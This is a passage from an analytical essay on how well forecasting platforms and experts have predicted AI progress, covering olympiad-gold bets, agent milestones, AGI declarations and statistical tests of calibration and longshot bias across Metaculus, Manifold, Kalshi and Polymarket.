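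Experts outside the platforms have also made some forecasts that were too low. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert predicted that the top score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed. However, the problems change over time, and later sets may be harder.

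Cotra's forecasts for 2026 quickly proved too low. In January, Cotra expected the longest software task that AI could complete half the time to reach 24 hours by December, but by March called the software forecasts "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed ten predictions on tasks from playing Pokémon to planning a wedding. Cotra judged AI was reaching them 30% to 50% faster than predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead and event planning and video roughly on schedule. Some of the grading is loose, and Cotra had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI. In January, several people whose views Cotra respects had thought the same predictions somewhat too bullish.

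## Agent milestones, competition results and declarations of AGI

Unlike benchmark questions, which resolve to a number, questions about whether AI can do a particular thing stay unsettled until someone demonstrates it, a competition tests it or a company announces it. Any of those steps can fail even when the AI is good enough. The best-known question of this kind was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six very hard problems for school students, where models from two companies reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

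### Gold at the mathematical olympiad

In February 2022, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a disagreement with fellow researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad up to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at more than 16%. Christiano had first thought that gold by 2025 was out of reach, and he raised his estimate only after looking at old problems and medal thresholds.

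A reader opened a Manifold market on the disagreement. In its first days, one trader reported betting the price down from 58% to 40%, which was still five times Christiano's figure.

By early 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had reached silver-medal standard and OpenAI had announced o3. The price in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* jumped to about 85%, and one trader spent 5,000 mana moving it from 81% to 82%. By July 12, 2025, days before the contest, it had fallen to 45%. Sceptics in the comments pointed out that Google had published nothing new about AlphaProof since the previous July, that the system had needed days for problems that contestants must finish in hours, and that o3 was bad at olympiad proofs. About 2,900 people had traded in the market.

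A week later, OpenAI reported that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42. Three former medallists had graded each proof for the company. Willison (2025) noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google's model got the same score on the same five problems. The olympiad's own graders certified Google's result.

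| Forecast | Made | Chance of gold by 2025 | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | −0.98 |
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% | −0.92 |
| AI experts | 2022 | 8.6% | −0.91 |
| Yudkowsky | February 2022 | over 16% | −0.84 at worst |
| Manifold, first days | 2022 | 40% | −0.60 |
| Manifold | early 2025 | 82% | −0.18 |
| Manifold | July 12, 2025 | 45% | −0.55 |

All seven rows concern one event, so they count as one case. By any of the Manifold prices, the crowd expected too little of AI. Unusually, its forecast was worse days before the contest than months earlier.

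Some of the forecasting error was due to luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems AI solved were no harder than ones it could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. Solving five was just enough for gold. A commenter on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* used difficulty ratings to work out that no olympiad in the previous 20 years had contained five problems that easy. With a more typical set, the same models might have missed gold, and the 45% forecast would have looked about right, or even high.

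Luck is a weaker excuse for the forecasts made in 2022. Christiano had already allowed for an easy year, estimating that an AI that could solve only the more routine kinds of problem would still win gold in 10% to 20% of years. Before the 2025 contest, he wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

### One medal, several answers

For months, traders argued about what would count. Christiano had meant an AI built before the olympiad it sat, but Yudkowsky had written of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", which might have allowed an attempt in December. Christiano eventually posted a long list of conditions on the market's page:

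- The AI had to finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours.
- Only fully correct answers counted.
- The company had to choose its system before seeing the problems, and could not make a hundred attempts and report the best.
- An attempt within a week of the contest got the benefit of the doubt on whether the company had adjusted its system.

Christiano would have raised his 8% estimate only to 10% if the rules had allowed attempts at the 2025 problems until the end of the year. The argument turned out not to matter, because both companies reported gold within days and said they had kept to the contest's time limits.

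The wording mattered a great deal on Polymarket. Its 2025 market was on whether "any AI" would win gold, but it named two outside projects as its sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad. The Grand Challenge required the AI's code to be public before the first day of the contest, a condition that Yudkowsky called a "foolish little real-world obstacle" in 2022. Neither company had published its model. NO sold for 99.9 cents in the last trades, after about $1 million in volume.

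The olympiad therefore counts as a case of too much optimism about AI if one uses only Polymarket's version of the question, and too little if one uses only Manifold's.

Polymarket opened a market for 2026 with the same two sources. YES stood at 61% in May, according to a copy of Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* By August, AI systems had scored full marks on that year's problems, but traders put 78.5% on NO, evidently because of the market's rules. The market runs until December 31, so its forecast error can't be measured yet.

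A stricter question, Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), resolved NO on July 29. Its creator relied on MathArena, a project that tests models on fresh contest problems, which found no publicly accessible model close to gold. One trader objected that researchers had just used prompts to get gold-level answers from an older model. The creator replied that the researchers had given it hints, and that anyone who already knows the solutions can steer a model towards them. If the same prompts also earned gold or near-gold in 2026, the creator promised to pay YES bettors double what they would have won. The NO reflects the ability only of models that the public could use that week.

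### Superforecasters, experts and a lost bet

The 2022 figures for superforecasters and experts come from a tournament on existential risks with 169 participants. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the results on four AI questions:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
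|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, comprehension of long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Forecasters answered the olympiad question with a year, and it resolved in 2025 only because the medal came early, so it probably should not be in those averages. Without it, the averages rise to 12% for superforecasters and 30% for experts. Both groups still expected too little, so the bias toward questions that resolved surprisingly early explains only a small part of the result.

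These forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected direct air capture to remove 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide in 2024 as it did, and they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be far cheaper than it was. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat simply extending the current trend.

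The tournament took place before 2023 and most participants were not platform users, so its results can't represent the crowds on Metaculus or Manifold. They are still some evidence that careful forecasters don't naturally expect too much of AI.

A public bet from the same year ended similarly. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu offered even odds that at most one of seven milestones would occur before 2026. The milestones included high scores on MATH and MMLU, olympiad gold, a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away, and a billion-dollar training run. Two people accepted. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, two years before the deadline.

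On the page for Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett wrote that he lost the bet because his timelines were too long and because he had not noticed that existing trends would reach enough of the milestones if they merely continued.

The Manifold price was 8% in February 2025. YES here means slow progress, so the error uses the reversed forecast:

(1 − 0.08) − 1 = −0.08

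The traders deserve little credit for that small error, since both bettors had given up more than a year earlier. The market also had only 17 traders.

### Agents and the problem of proof

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by clicking through websites. Questions about agents are unusually likely to resolve NO for lack of proof, because they resolve YES only if someone arranges a successful demonstration before the deadline. This raises the signed error unless traders allow for it.

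Manifold's *Will AI automate GUIs by end of 2024?* (2024) asked whether AI could use the windows and buttons of ordinary software about as well as a person. For the market to resolve YES, its creator, blindfolded and using only voice commands, had to get an AI agent to resolve it within 30 minutes.

When the market opened in January 2024, AI models clearly weren't capable enough. One trader cited a test in which GPT-4V, OpenAI's model for text and images, completed 16% of web tasks, compared with 89% for people. By the deadline, the obstacles were more practical. The creator tried a demonstration version of Claude that could operate a computer, but it had no voice control and kept crashing when it hit limits on how often it could call the model. Commenters suggested ways to connect the components, but the creator thought that several hours of custom programming for one market "wouldn't prove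 anything". The creator resolved the market NO and offered refunds to anyone who had read the question differently.

The market resolved NO partly because nobody had demonstrated the ability, although failing to recover from a routine error is also a real weakness in an agent. One trader who had bought YES accepted the outcome because anyone sure of the AI's ability could have built the missing parts before the deadline. That is a fair point about the market, but the NO is still a poor measure of what AI could do.

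Some forecasts were off by only weeks. Manifold's *Will a consumer-grade autonomous AI be released by an established tech firm* resolved NO on January 1, 2025. Later that month OpenAI launched Operator, which might well have qualified, since it could book flights, order groceries and complete other tasks on websites. Operator helped another Manifold market resolve YES, on whether the 2025 predictions in the scenario *AI 2027* would come true. One of those predictions, that agents would exist but stumble, was a much easier standard to meet.

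In other cases the trouble was a vague standard. AutoGPT is a program that puts a language model in a loop and lets it give itself instructions. In 2023 it tended to wander off its task or get stuck. Manifold's *Will AutoGPT-style AI Agents mostly work before the end of 2024?* stood at 17% shortly before the deadline, and its creator, who had never written a fixed test, was leaning towards resolving it at 50% or 75%. Manifold allows such partial answers. The same price then gives very different errors:

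| Resolution | Signed error |
|---|---|
| NO | 0.17 − 0 = +0.17 |
| 50% | 0.17 − 0.50 = −0.33 |
| 75% | 0.17 − 0.75 = −0.58 |

The creator and a trader disagreed about the meaning of the question at least as much as about AI. The creator was impressed by new reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. The trader answered that o1 was not an agent, because it gives a single reply and then stops, and that the trader's own team had tried the coding agent Devin and not found it useful.

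A word like "regularly" causes similar trouble. In Manifold's *Will AI agents be able to regularly code small features for us*, someone described an agent that changed about 200 lines across nine files to add a way to delete spam comments. A sceptical trader asked for two or three better examples, saying they should be easy to find if agents did this all the time.

Metaculus' *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery* (2025) asked whether a major AI interface would handle such an order before 2026, and the crowd put the probability at 75%. Metaculus annulled the question on January 30, twenty days after opening it. The error (forecast minus outcome) would have been −0.25 if the question had resolved YES and +0.75 if NO, so excluding it could noticeably affect the results of a small sample.

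Software made from a prompt raises the same difficulty, even without a market. Ajeya Cotra had predicted that AI would be able to make a decent two-hour visual novel (a simple choose-your-own-adventure game) from a one-paragraph description. The evidence in Planned Obsolescence's mid-2026 review was a number of games on sale that their makers advertised as almost entirely AI-made. Cotra suspected that most had taken more human work than writing one paragraph, but thought a good agent could probably meet the standard if somebody set it up. AI clearly still lacked the ability to meet the harder version of the standard, a visual novel decidedly better than a well-regarded existing one.

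Few of these agent questions have a market price recorded on a known date before the outcome, so they provide very little evidence that crowds expected too much.

### Waiting for a company to declare AGI

Whether a company declares that it has built AGI depends on how it defines AGI, its legal advice and how much it wants publicity, as well as on its models. Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* (2025) resolved No on August 8, 2025, the day after the model came out. A Metaculus question with a 30-day window for OpenAI to make the claim also resolved No. In late October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 1% chance that any major laboratory would claim AGI by the end of that year.

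Real-money traders thought an announcement somewhat more likely in 2026. In late 2025, The Information reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI during the following year. By April 2026, Kalshi's odds, as copied in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, were 15% for before 2027, 26% for before 2028 and 44% for before 2030. Under the rules, the outcome depends entirely on what OpenAI itself says.

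If the year ends without an announcement, the 15% forecast will have an error of +0.15. That would be very weak evidence that the traders were too hopeful. Compare them with a doubter who thought the right figure was 5%. The doubter gave NO a 95% chance and the traders gave it 85%, so a NO favours the doubter by:

0.95 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.12

A YES would favour the traders by a factor of 0.15 ÷ 0.05 = 3. About 21 independent NOs at these prices would favour the doubter by ten to one, but questions about what one company will announce are far from independent.

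The two possible outcomes of the olympiad bet were also unequal as evidence. Taking Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%, the gold result favoured his forecast over Christiano's 8% by two to one. Had every AI failed through 2025, the result would have favoured Christiano's by only 0.92 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.1 to one. Among milestones that forecasters considered unlikely, those that happen provide most of the evidence, so even a long list of those that didn't can show little.

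### Metaculus's date for weakly general AI

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) asks about a lower standard than most definitions of AGI. A single system has to pass several tests, including a Turing test (convincing judges in conversation that it is human), the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, and the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Its median has moved a long way in both directions:

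| Forecast as of | Median | Middle half of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | May 2, 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 |
| End of August 2025 | April 19, 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 |
| End of October 2025 | October 17, 2027 | |
| June 2026 | June 23, 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 |
| October 26, 2026 | September 3, 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |

Over the year to June 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI moved nearly 14 months later, so the expected wait grew. It then moved nearly ten months earlier between June and October. The forecast for a more demanding "general AI" also moved earlier over those months, from February 2033 to November 2030.

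The Metaculus median was at an earlier date, October 18, 2025, when a user opened Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* Manifold traders put the probability at 29% in March 2025. The market's creator planned to follow expert opinion when resolving it. He broadly expected AI to qualify but was betting on NO because he doubted that the experts would admit it. Other traders asked what would happen if nobody ever ran the Turing test.

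The Metaculus question was still open on October 26, 2026, and its scheduled resolution date is in 2200. It can still go into a provisional count. Spreading the July 2025 forecast evenly between its 25% date and its median gives this chance of arrival by that day in October:

25 + 25 × (302 ÷ 490) ≈ 40%

If weakly general AI had not arrived by October 26, 2026, the error is +0.40. The question was still open on that date, but this does not prove that it hadn't arrived. Under the rules copied from Metaculus (2023), a confident and credible statement from the developers can be enough for a system to qualify, and in a dispute the question's author and two AI experts vote. The question then resolves to the date on which someone first publicly described the qualifying system, which may be long before the vote. The October 2025 median now looks at least a year too early, but it would turn out to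 be slightly too late if the panel eventually chose a system described in the summer of 2025.

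## Testing all the questions together for a consistent direction of error

Testing whether crowds usually err in one direction requires averaging their errors over many independent questions and estimating how far luck alone could move that average. A single case, such as a model released later than predicted or a gold medal won earlier, can't show a general tendency. The effect of luck is easy to estimate, and it is large enough that most collections of AI forecasts are too small to support firm conclusions.

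### What twenty questions can show

For yes-or-no questions, the test uses the average signed error. A calibrated crowd's average is zero in the long run, but in any real sample it will be somewhat above or below. If p is the forecast, the typical size of that chance variation, called the standard error, for n independent questions is:

√(average of p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Take twenty questions, ten with a forecast of 30% and ten with a forecast of 70%. For all of them p × (1 − p) is 0.21, so:

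√(0.21 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.10

Researchers usually treat a result as evidence only if it is at least about two standard errors from zero, because luck produces one that large about 5% of the time. Here the average would have to be at least about 0.20 above or below zero. The crowd expected ten YES answers, so that would mean about six or fewer, or about fourteen or more.

A real lean could easily be smaller than that. If the crowd's forecasts were 8 points too high on every question, a sample of twenty would reach the two-standard-error line only about 12% of the time. For an 80% chance of reaching it, the true lean has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which requires:

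(2.8 ÷ 0.08)² × 0.21 ≈ 257 questions

For date and score questions, the test uses the average outcome position. The even spread expected of a calibrated crowd has an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √12, or about 0.29. With twenty questions:

0.29 ÷ √20 ≈ 0.065

The average position would therefore have to be above 63% or below 37% to count as evidence that the crowd erred consistently in one direction. The crowd's true average would have to be about 68% or 32% for an analyst to have an 80% chance of detecting the error.

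The standard deviation of 0.29 is too low if the crowd is overconfident, because more of the outcome positions are then near 0% and 100%, so they vary more. If every position were at 0% or 100%, the standard error for twenty questions would be 11 points instead of 6.5. Overconfidence is a realistic worry, since only two of 16 numeric results in the July 2021 study fell in the middle half of the crowd's range. When there are enough positions, calculating the standard deviation from them is safer.

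It is also best to report the two averages separately because they measure different things. An average signed error of +0.10 and an average position of 60% both look like a lean of ten points.

### Ten launches and benchmark results

Here is the test on five model launches and five benchmark results, each counted once with an early forecast that gives a useful figure:

| Launch or benchmark | Outcome position |
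|---|---|
| GPT-5 | at least 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 | at least 80% |
| Grok 5 | at least 83% |
| Claude 5 | about 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | at most 64% |
| FrontierMath, 2025 | at least 75% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 45% |
| Cybench, 2025 | at most 25% |
| RE-Bench, 2025 | 66% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, 2025 | 53% |

If we treat the limits as exact values, the average is 56%, with a standard error of 9 points for ten questions. This suggests a slight tendency to expect too much, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Depending on the true values of the uncertain positions, the average could be anywhere from 47% to 66%, and even 66% is less than two standard errors from 50%.

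Nobody chose these ten cases by a rule, and no formula can correct for that. The table includes Grok 5, which was still unreleased, because it was already late enough to give a useful figure. By the same standard, the table should include the 2026 question on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose position can't end above about 6%. Adding it lowers the average to 52%. The ten cases therefore give no good evidence of a bias, but they are also probably too few to reveal a real bias of ten points, which takes about 65 independent questions to detect reliably.

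### Metaculus's AI record up to 2023

The largest direct test of whether forecasts on AI questions err consistently in one direction is now more than three years old. In 2019 the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus forecasts on 111 questions about AI progress, with prizes for good forecasters. Javier Prieto analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023 in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, using an aggregate that gives more weight to forecasters with good records.

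Prieto checked whether the results fell evenly across the crowd's probability curves, which is the outcome-position test with the direction reversed. Across all 69 questions, the results were close enough to even that there was no evidence of a consistent error in either direction. With that many independent questions, the standard error of the average position is about 3.5 percentile points, so the test would probably have detected an average shift of ten points.

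Errors in opposite directions offset each other in the overall result. Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks, and too much growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as technology companies' market values, but by no more than luck could explain. If half the questions in a sample have an average position of 40% and the other half 60%, the overall average is 50%, the same as if neither half leaned in any direction. An analyst should therefore test each kind of question separately, although each group then has fewer questions and a larger standard error.

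Prieto was rightly wary of concluding that AI improved quickly on tests while its effects on the wider world lagged behind. Several of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with training AI. The number of papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. The pattern also didn't last, since respondents to the AI Digest survey for 2025 underestimated AI companies' revenue most.

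When forecasters were too hopeful, they were usually far too hopeful. The true value was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of the crowd's forecast than between the 10th percentile and the median. If the crowd were calibrated, four times as many results would fall between those two points as below the 10th percentile. Most of the answers came before or just after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they are weak evidence of how forecasters behaved once AI was getting widespread attention.

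In 2023 Metaculus also reviewed its own record on AI, partly to answer a critic's claim that its yes-or-no forecasts were "near chance". The critic had found a Brier score of 0.237 on a subset of the questions, close to the 0.25 from always answering 50%. On all 64 settled yes-or-no questions about AI, the community prediction scored 0.207. In Metaculus's simulations, even a perfectly calibrated crowd making the same forecasts scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the mediocre score may only mean that the questions were hard.

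The community prediction did better on 88 questions with numeric or date answers. Metaculus turned each probability curve into a yes-or-no forecast at every possible threshold and averaged the Brier scores. The average was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spread probability evenly over the range.

None of these scores shows the direction of the errors, and for that Metaculus referred readers to the 2021 study. The Brier score does help in one way. For a calibrated crowd, the expected Brier score equals the average of p × (1 − p), so it gives a rough standard error for the average signed error:

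√(0.207 ÷ 64) ≈ 0.057

Metaculus analyzed all 64 settled yes-or-no questions about AI on its site. With so few questions, the average forecast would have had to be about 11 percentage points too high or too low for the error to be distinguishable from chance. Metaculus could not rule out that its crowd was perfectly calibrated, but it could not have ruled out a moderate tendency to forecast too high or too low either.

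### Manifold's 4,215 AI markets

Manifold has many more questions. In *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, Expertium found that early prices were about 8 points too high across all topics. The data included 4,215 markets tagged as AI, of which 31.8% resolved YES.

It is tempting to read the 31.8% as a sign of hype, especially since about 36% of all the markets resolved YES. But the error depends on the average price:

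| Average early price of AI markets | Share resolving YES | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31.8% | +0.08 |
| 32% | 31.8% | about 0 |
| 25% | 31.8% | −0.07 |

Expertium did not publish the average price by topic, so any of these rows could be correct. The share of YES answers also varied within AI, from 24% for markets about AI safety to 37% for markets about technical AI timelines, perhaps only because people wrote different kinds of questions about the two subjects.

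Expertium published a measure of accuracy by topic, on which a forecaster who always predicts the topic's share of YES answers scores 0 and a perfect forecaster scores 1. AI markets scored 0.17 three days after opening, 0.31 at the midpoint and 0.64 three days before the end. Early prices in AI markets were only a little more useful than knowing that about a third of such markets resolve YES. US politics markets did better early on, at 0.25.

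The 8-point figure for all topics is uncertain because Expertium filtered the markets by lifespan and final number of traders, which nobody knew when the early prices formed. The two filters probably distort the result in opposite directions. Excluding markets that lasted less than a week removes some that quickly resolved YES, which makes prices look too high. Excluding markets with fewer than three traders probably removes more NOs than YESes, which makes prices look too low.

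Expertium at first expected to fix this within hours, but found no easy way to compare the same set of markets at all three times without using later information, and decided to withdraw the post. The figures are best treated as preliminary.

Some of the early excess also comes from Manifold's default opening price. *Crowds Believe in You* reports that most Manifold markets open at the default of 50%, while fewer than half resolve YES. On markets that were not about the creator's own goals, prices were 7.6 points too high before anyone had traded. Expertium's early prices also clustered around 50%. An average taken three days after opening therefore mixes real opinions with a starting price that many creators never chose. If 36% of markets resolve YES, every market still at 50% adds an expected error of +0.14, whatever its subject.

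### Kalshi's tilt towards YES

A comparison by topic is possible on Kalshi, where Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, compared prices with outcomes. For each market with enough trading, they took the average YES price over the first 80% of its trading life and gave every market equal weight:

| Kind of market | YES price minus share resolving YES, in points | Standard error |
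|---|---|---|
| One named person or company | +4.5 | 0.44 |
| Entertainment | +3.1 | 0.49 |
| Other | +2.4 | 0.19 |
| Sports | +1.3 | 0.15 |
| Politics | +1.1 | 0.58 |
| Weather | +1.0 | 0.19 |
| Economic figures, share indexes and asset prices | +0.2 | 0.11 |

Prices for economic figures and financial assets were almost exactly right, which is good evidence that the YES tilt did not extend to every subject. The tilt was strongest in markets about one person or company, such as whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. In those markets, contracts priced in the forties paid out 37% of the time. *Better To Bet On 'No' In Order To Win Money At Kalshi* (Edelstein, 2026) reported in an earlier version that contracts at around 46% had paid out 21% of the time, but the later figure of 37% is the one to use.

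Bartlett and O'Hara have no separate category for AI. A model launch fits their definition of a single-company market, because a few employees know far more about the date than anyone else. But they sorted markets automatically by code, and their list of single-company markets includes 41 about OpenAI's governance and no group for model releases, so launch markets may be among the "other" markets. In either case, Kalshi traders could overprice AI launches by two to five points without being more optimistic about AI than about celebrities.

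Bartlett and O'Hara also explain why traders don't correct the prices. In single-name markets, people who accepted an existing offer bought YES on about 61% of contracts, but only about a third of contracts resolved YES. Someone who sold YES to all these buyers would have earned $9.9 million before fees, more than twice the profit from trading on both sides. But the seller's returns would have varied more than three times as much from market to market, and the fifth of markets where the seller did worst all resolved YES. Sellers lose most when the buyer knows something they don't, which is a danger if the buyer might work at the company releasing the model.

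The tilt also seems to have grown. In single-name markets, buyers' tendency to pick the wrong side was close to zero through 2023 and most of 2024, then rose steadily into early 2026, so a correction estimated from 2024 prices could be too small for 2026. The 80% window also has a weakness, because nobody can know when a market has reached 80% of its trading life while it is still open. Over the markets' full lives, which include late prices that have already moved close to the answer, the gap for single-name markets falls from 4.5 points to 2.3.

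### Longshot bias can look like optimism

Most other large studies find a different pattern, called favourite-longshot bias. Traders pay too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, measured it on 46,282 Kalshi contracts, using prices from the last ten days before closing. Their estimate for all topics, with prices and errors in cents, is:

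outcome − price = −1.74 + 0.034 × price

A 10-cent contract was overpriced by about 1.4 cents and a 90-cent contract was underpriced by about 1.3 cents, while a 50-cent contract was priced almost exactly right. But by the same method, YES contracts on entertainment were too expensive even at 90 cents, which fits the tilt Bartlett and O'Hara found. Bürgi and colleagues did not analyse AI separately either.

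Polymarket shows the longshot pattern too. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) finds it in most categories, with low-priced events happening less often than their prices imply and high-priced events happening more often. *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton thesis on 188,509 Polymarket markets, finds the bias in every category and finds that it is worse further ahead of the outcome. When the thesis accounted for related markets on the same event, such as those with different deadlines, the margins of error widened enough that the bias was no longer statistically significant at two of the time horizons.

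Heavy buying of YES does not necessarily make it too expensive, because the price may not move much if enough other people are willing to sell. According to Investment Officer, the finance researchers Felix Reichenbach and Martin Walther analyzed 124 million Polymarket trades and found that traders bought YES too often, but that prices were still good estimates of probability.

Longshot bias matters here because it can look like optimism about AI. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, fitted a correction to 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket:

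log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). A negative a means that YES is generally overpriced, while b above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, the longshot pattern. Le's average b on Kalshi was 1.32 for prices more than a month before the outcome. At that value, if a is zero, a price of 70% corresponds to a true chance of about 75%, and a price of 30% to about 25%.

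In a sample with equal numbers of 70% and 30% questions, the errors of −0.05 and +0.05 cancel out. In a sample of only 30% questions, the average error is +0.05, even though traders have no general preference for YES. Many AI questions are about milestones that the crowd thinks unlikely, so a collection of them could show a positive average error for this reason alone. Analysts can guard against this by comparing AI questions with non-AI questions at the same price.

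Le focused on b and did not publish the values of a, which would show any tilt toward YES. Le also put technology launches in an "other" group, which made up 42.5% of Polymarket markets, and did not analyse that group by topic.

Small samples can't separate these patterns. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) includes a case study of 160 Polymarket markets priced at about 55% or less. The prices implied 60 YES answers, but there were 50. The average signed error is 10 ÷ 160, or about +0.06, with a standard error of at most 0.04. *Winning by Peeking* concludes that the data are consistent with longshot bias but too few to establish it. Most tests of AI forecasts have had fewer than 160 questions.

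### Subtracting the error on other topics

To find out whether crowds are too hopeful about AI in particular, we can subtract the error they make on other topics:

AI-specific error = average signed error on AI questions − average signed error on comparable questions

Suppose 100 independent AI questions have an average error of +0.10, and 400 comparable questions about other subjects have an average of +0.06. The AI-specific error is +0.04. Both averages are uncertain, so the standard error of the difference combines the two:

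√(0.21 ÷ 100 + 0.21 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.05

After the subtraction, the remainder is smaller than its standard error, so it is weak evidence of AI hype. The +0.10 alone looks like stronger evidence because it is about two standard errors from zero.

The comparison questions need to come from the same platform and period as the AI questions, with similar prices and similar time left before their deadlines. They should also have the same form, so any-day questions about AI should be compared with any-day questions about other subjects. For date and score questions, the equivalent is to subtract the average outcome position on other subjects from the position on AI questions.

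Published figures allow a rough version of this test for older Metaculus questions. In the July 2021 study, the average signed error on 41 yes-or-no questions about AI was +0.16. Hoga and Lehmann's figures for any-day questions on all subjects give +0.11. The difference is +0.05, with a standard error of about 0.07 for 41 questions. Roughly two thirds of the apparent optimism about AI was therefore Metaculus users' usual error on questions of that form, and the rest could easily be luck. The comparison is loose because the two studies covered different periods and took their forecasts at different times.

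No published study appears to have done this subtraction for AI questions asked between 2023 and 2026. The Kalshi and Polymarket studies report prices and outcomes but don't separate out AI questions. Expertium's Manifold study does, but it doesn't give their average price.

The missing calculation should not be very hard. Expertium published the code for collecting Manifold's prices, so someone could average the early prices of the AI markets and compare them with similar markets on other subjects, leaving out the thousands of New Year's resolutions. Even if duplicates reduced the 4,215 AI markets to the equivalent of 420 independent ones, the standard error would be only about 2 points. With a much larger comparison group, that would be enough to detect an AI-specific lean of six or seven points about 80% of the time.

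## Deciding whether to adjust a current forecast

Suppose a market gives a 60% chance that the fictional company Northmoor will release Tern 4 before July 1, 2027. Someone who remembers how late GPT-5, DeepSeek V4 and Grok 5 were might lower that to 50%. Whether they should depends on why the earlier forecasts missed. Some possible causes would make prices too high on every subject, while others would affect only questions worded in particular ways.

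### Why earlier forecasts may have missed

Traders may have trusted companies' schedules and launch rumours too much. If so, launch forecasts would be too early, mostly when a company had hinted at a date, and forecasts of test scores would not have the same error. The trader who bought DeepSeek V4 at 80% because of press reports fits this explanation. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Company leaders were the main group that expected too much, but only slightly too much. Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

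That can change a forecast a lot. If Northmoor's chief executive promised Tern 4 in six months and the market's deadline were nine months away, an even spread over Todd's range would give:

(9 − 6) ÷ (18 − 6) = 25%

The rule is rough, and Todd applied it to future AI capabilities rather than product launches. But it is still worth checking whether a 60% forecast is based on anything besides the company's own claims.

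Lists of failed predictions make overestimation of AI progress look worse than it is. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among five settled predictions, but the site collects the most publicized predictions, which tend to be extreme. The misses include Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. A commenter on *2025 in AI predictions* also thought Amodei was probably wrong, but would not have been surprised if the true figure was quite high.

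A question about a named product can resolve NO because the company changes the name, even when the technology arrives on time. If there is a 70% chance that Northmoor releases its next top model by the deadline, and an 86% chance that it calls such a model Tern 4, the chance of YES is about 60%. Grok 5 is the clearest real case, since xAI released three other models while traders waited for it. The risk of a name change can justify lowering a forecast about Tern 4, but not one about AI progress, because it matters only when the rules require a specific name.

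Companies can also develop an ability before they release it. OpenAI's olympiad result came from an experimental model, and the Manifold market that required a publicly accessible one resolved NO the same month. If this explanation is right, questions about public use will resolve later than questions about a laboratory's own results. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116. Deployment probably doesn't account for the whole 69-year gap, because wording alone can move answers to such surveys by 10 to 15 years.

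The tendency of markets to overprice YES has the most evidence behind it, from studies of many thousands of markets. It is a reason to lower some 60% prices, but it should lead to similar errors on any questions of the same form, whether or not they are about AI.

Money tied up in long markets matters less at 60% than it might seem. Suppose a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere, and the platform pays no interest on bets. With a year to go, buying NO at 40 cents is worthwhile only if it is worth at least:

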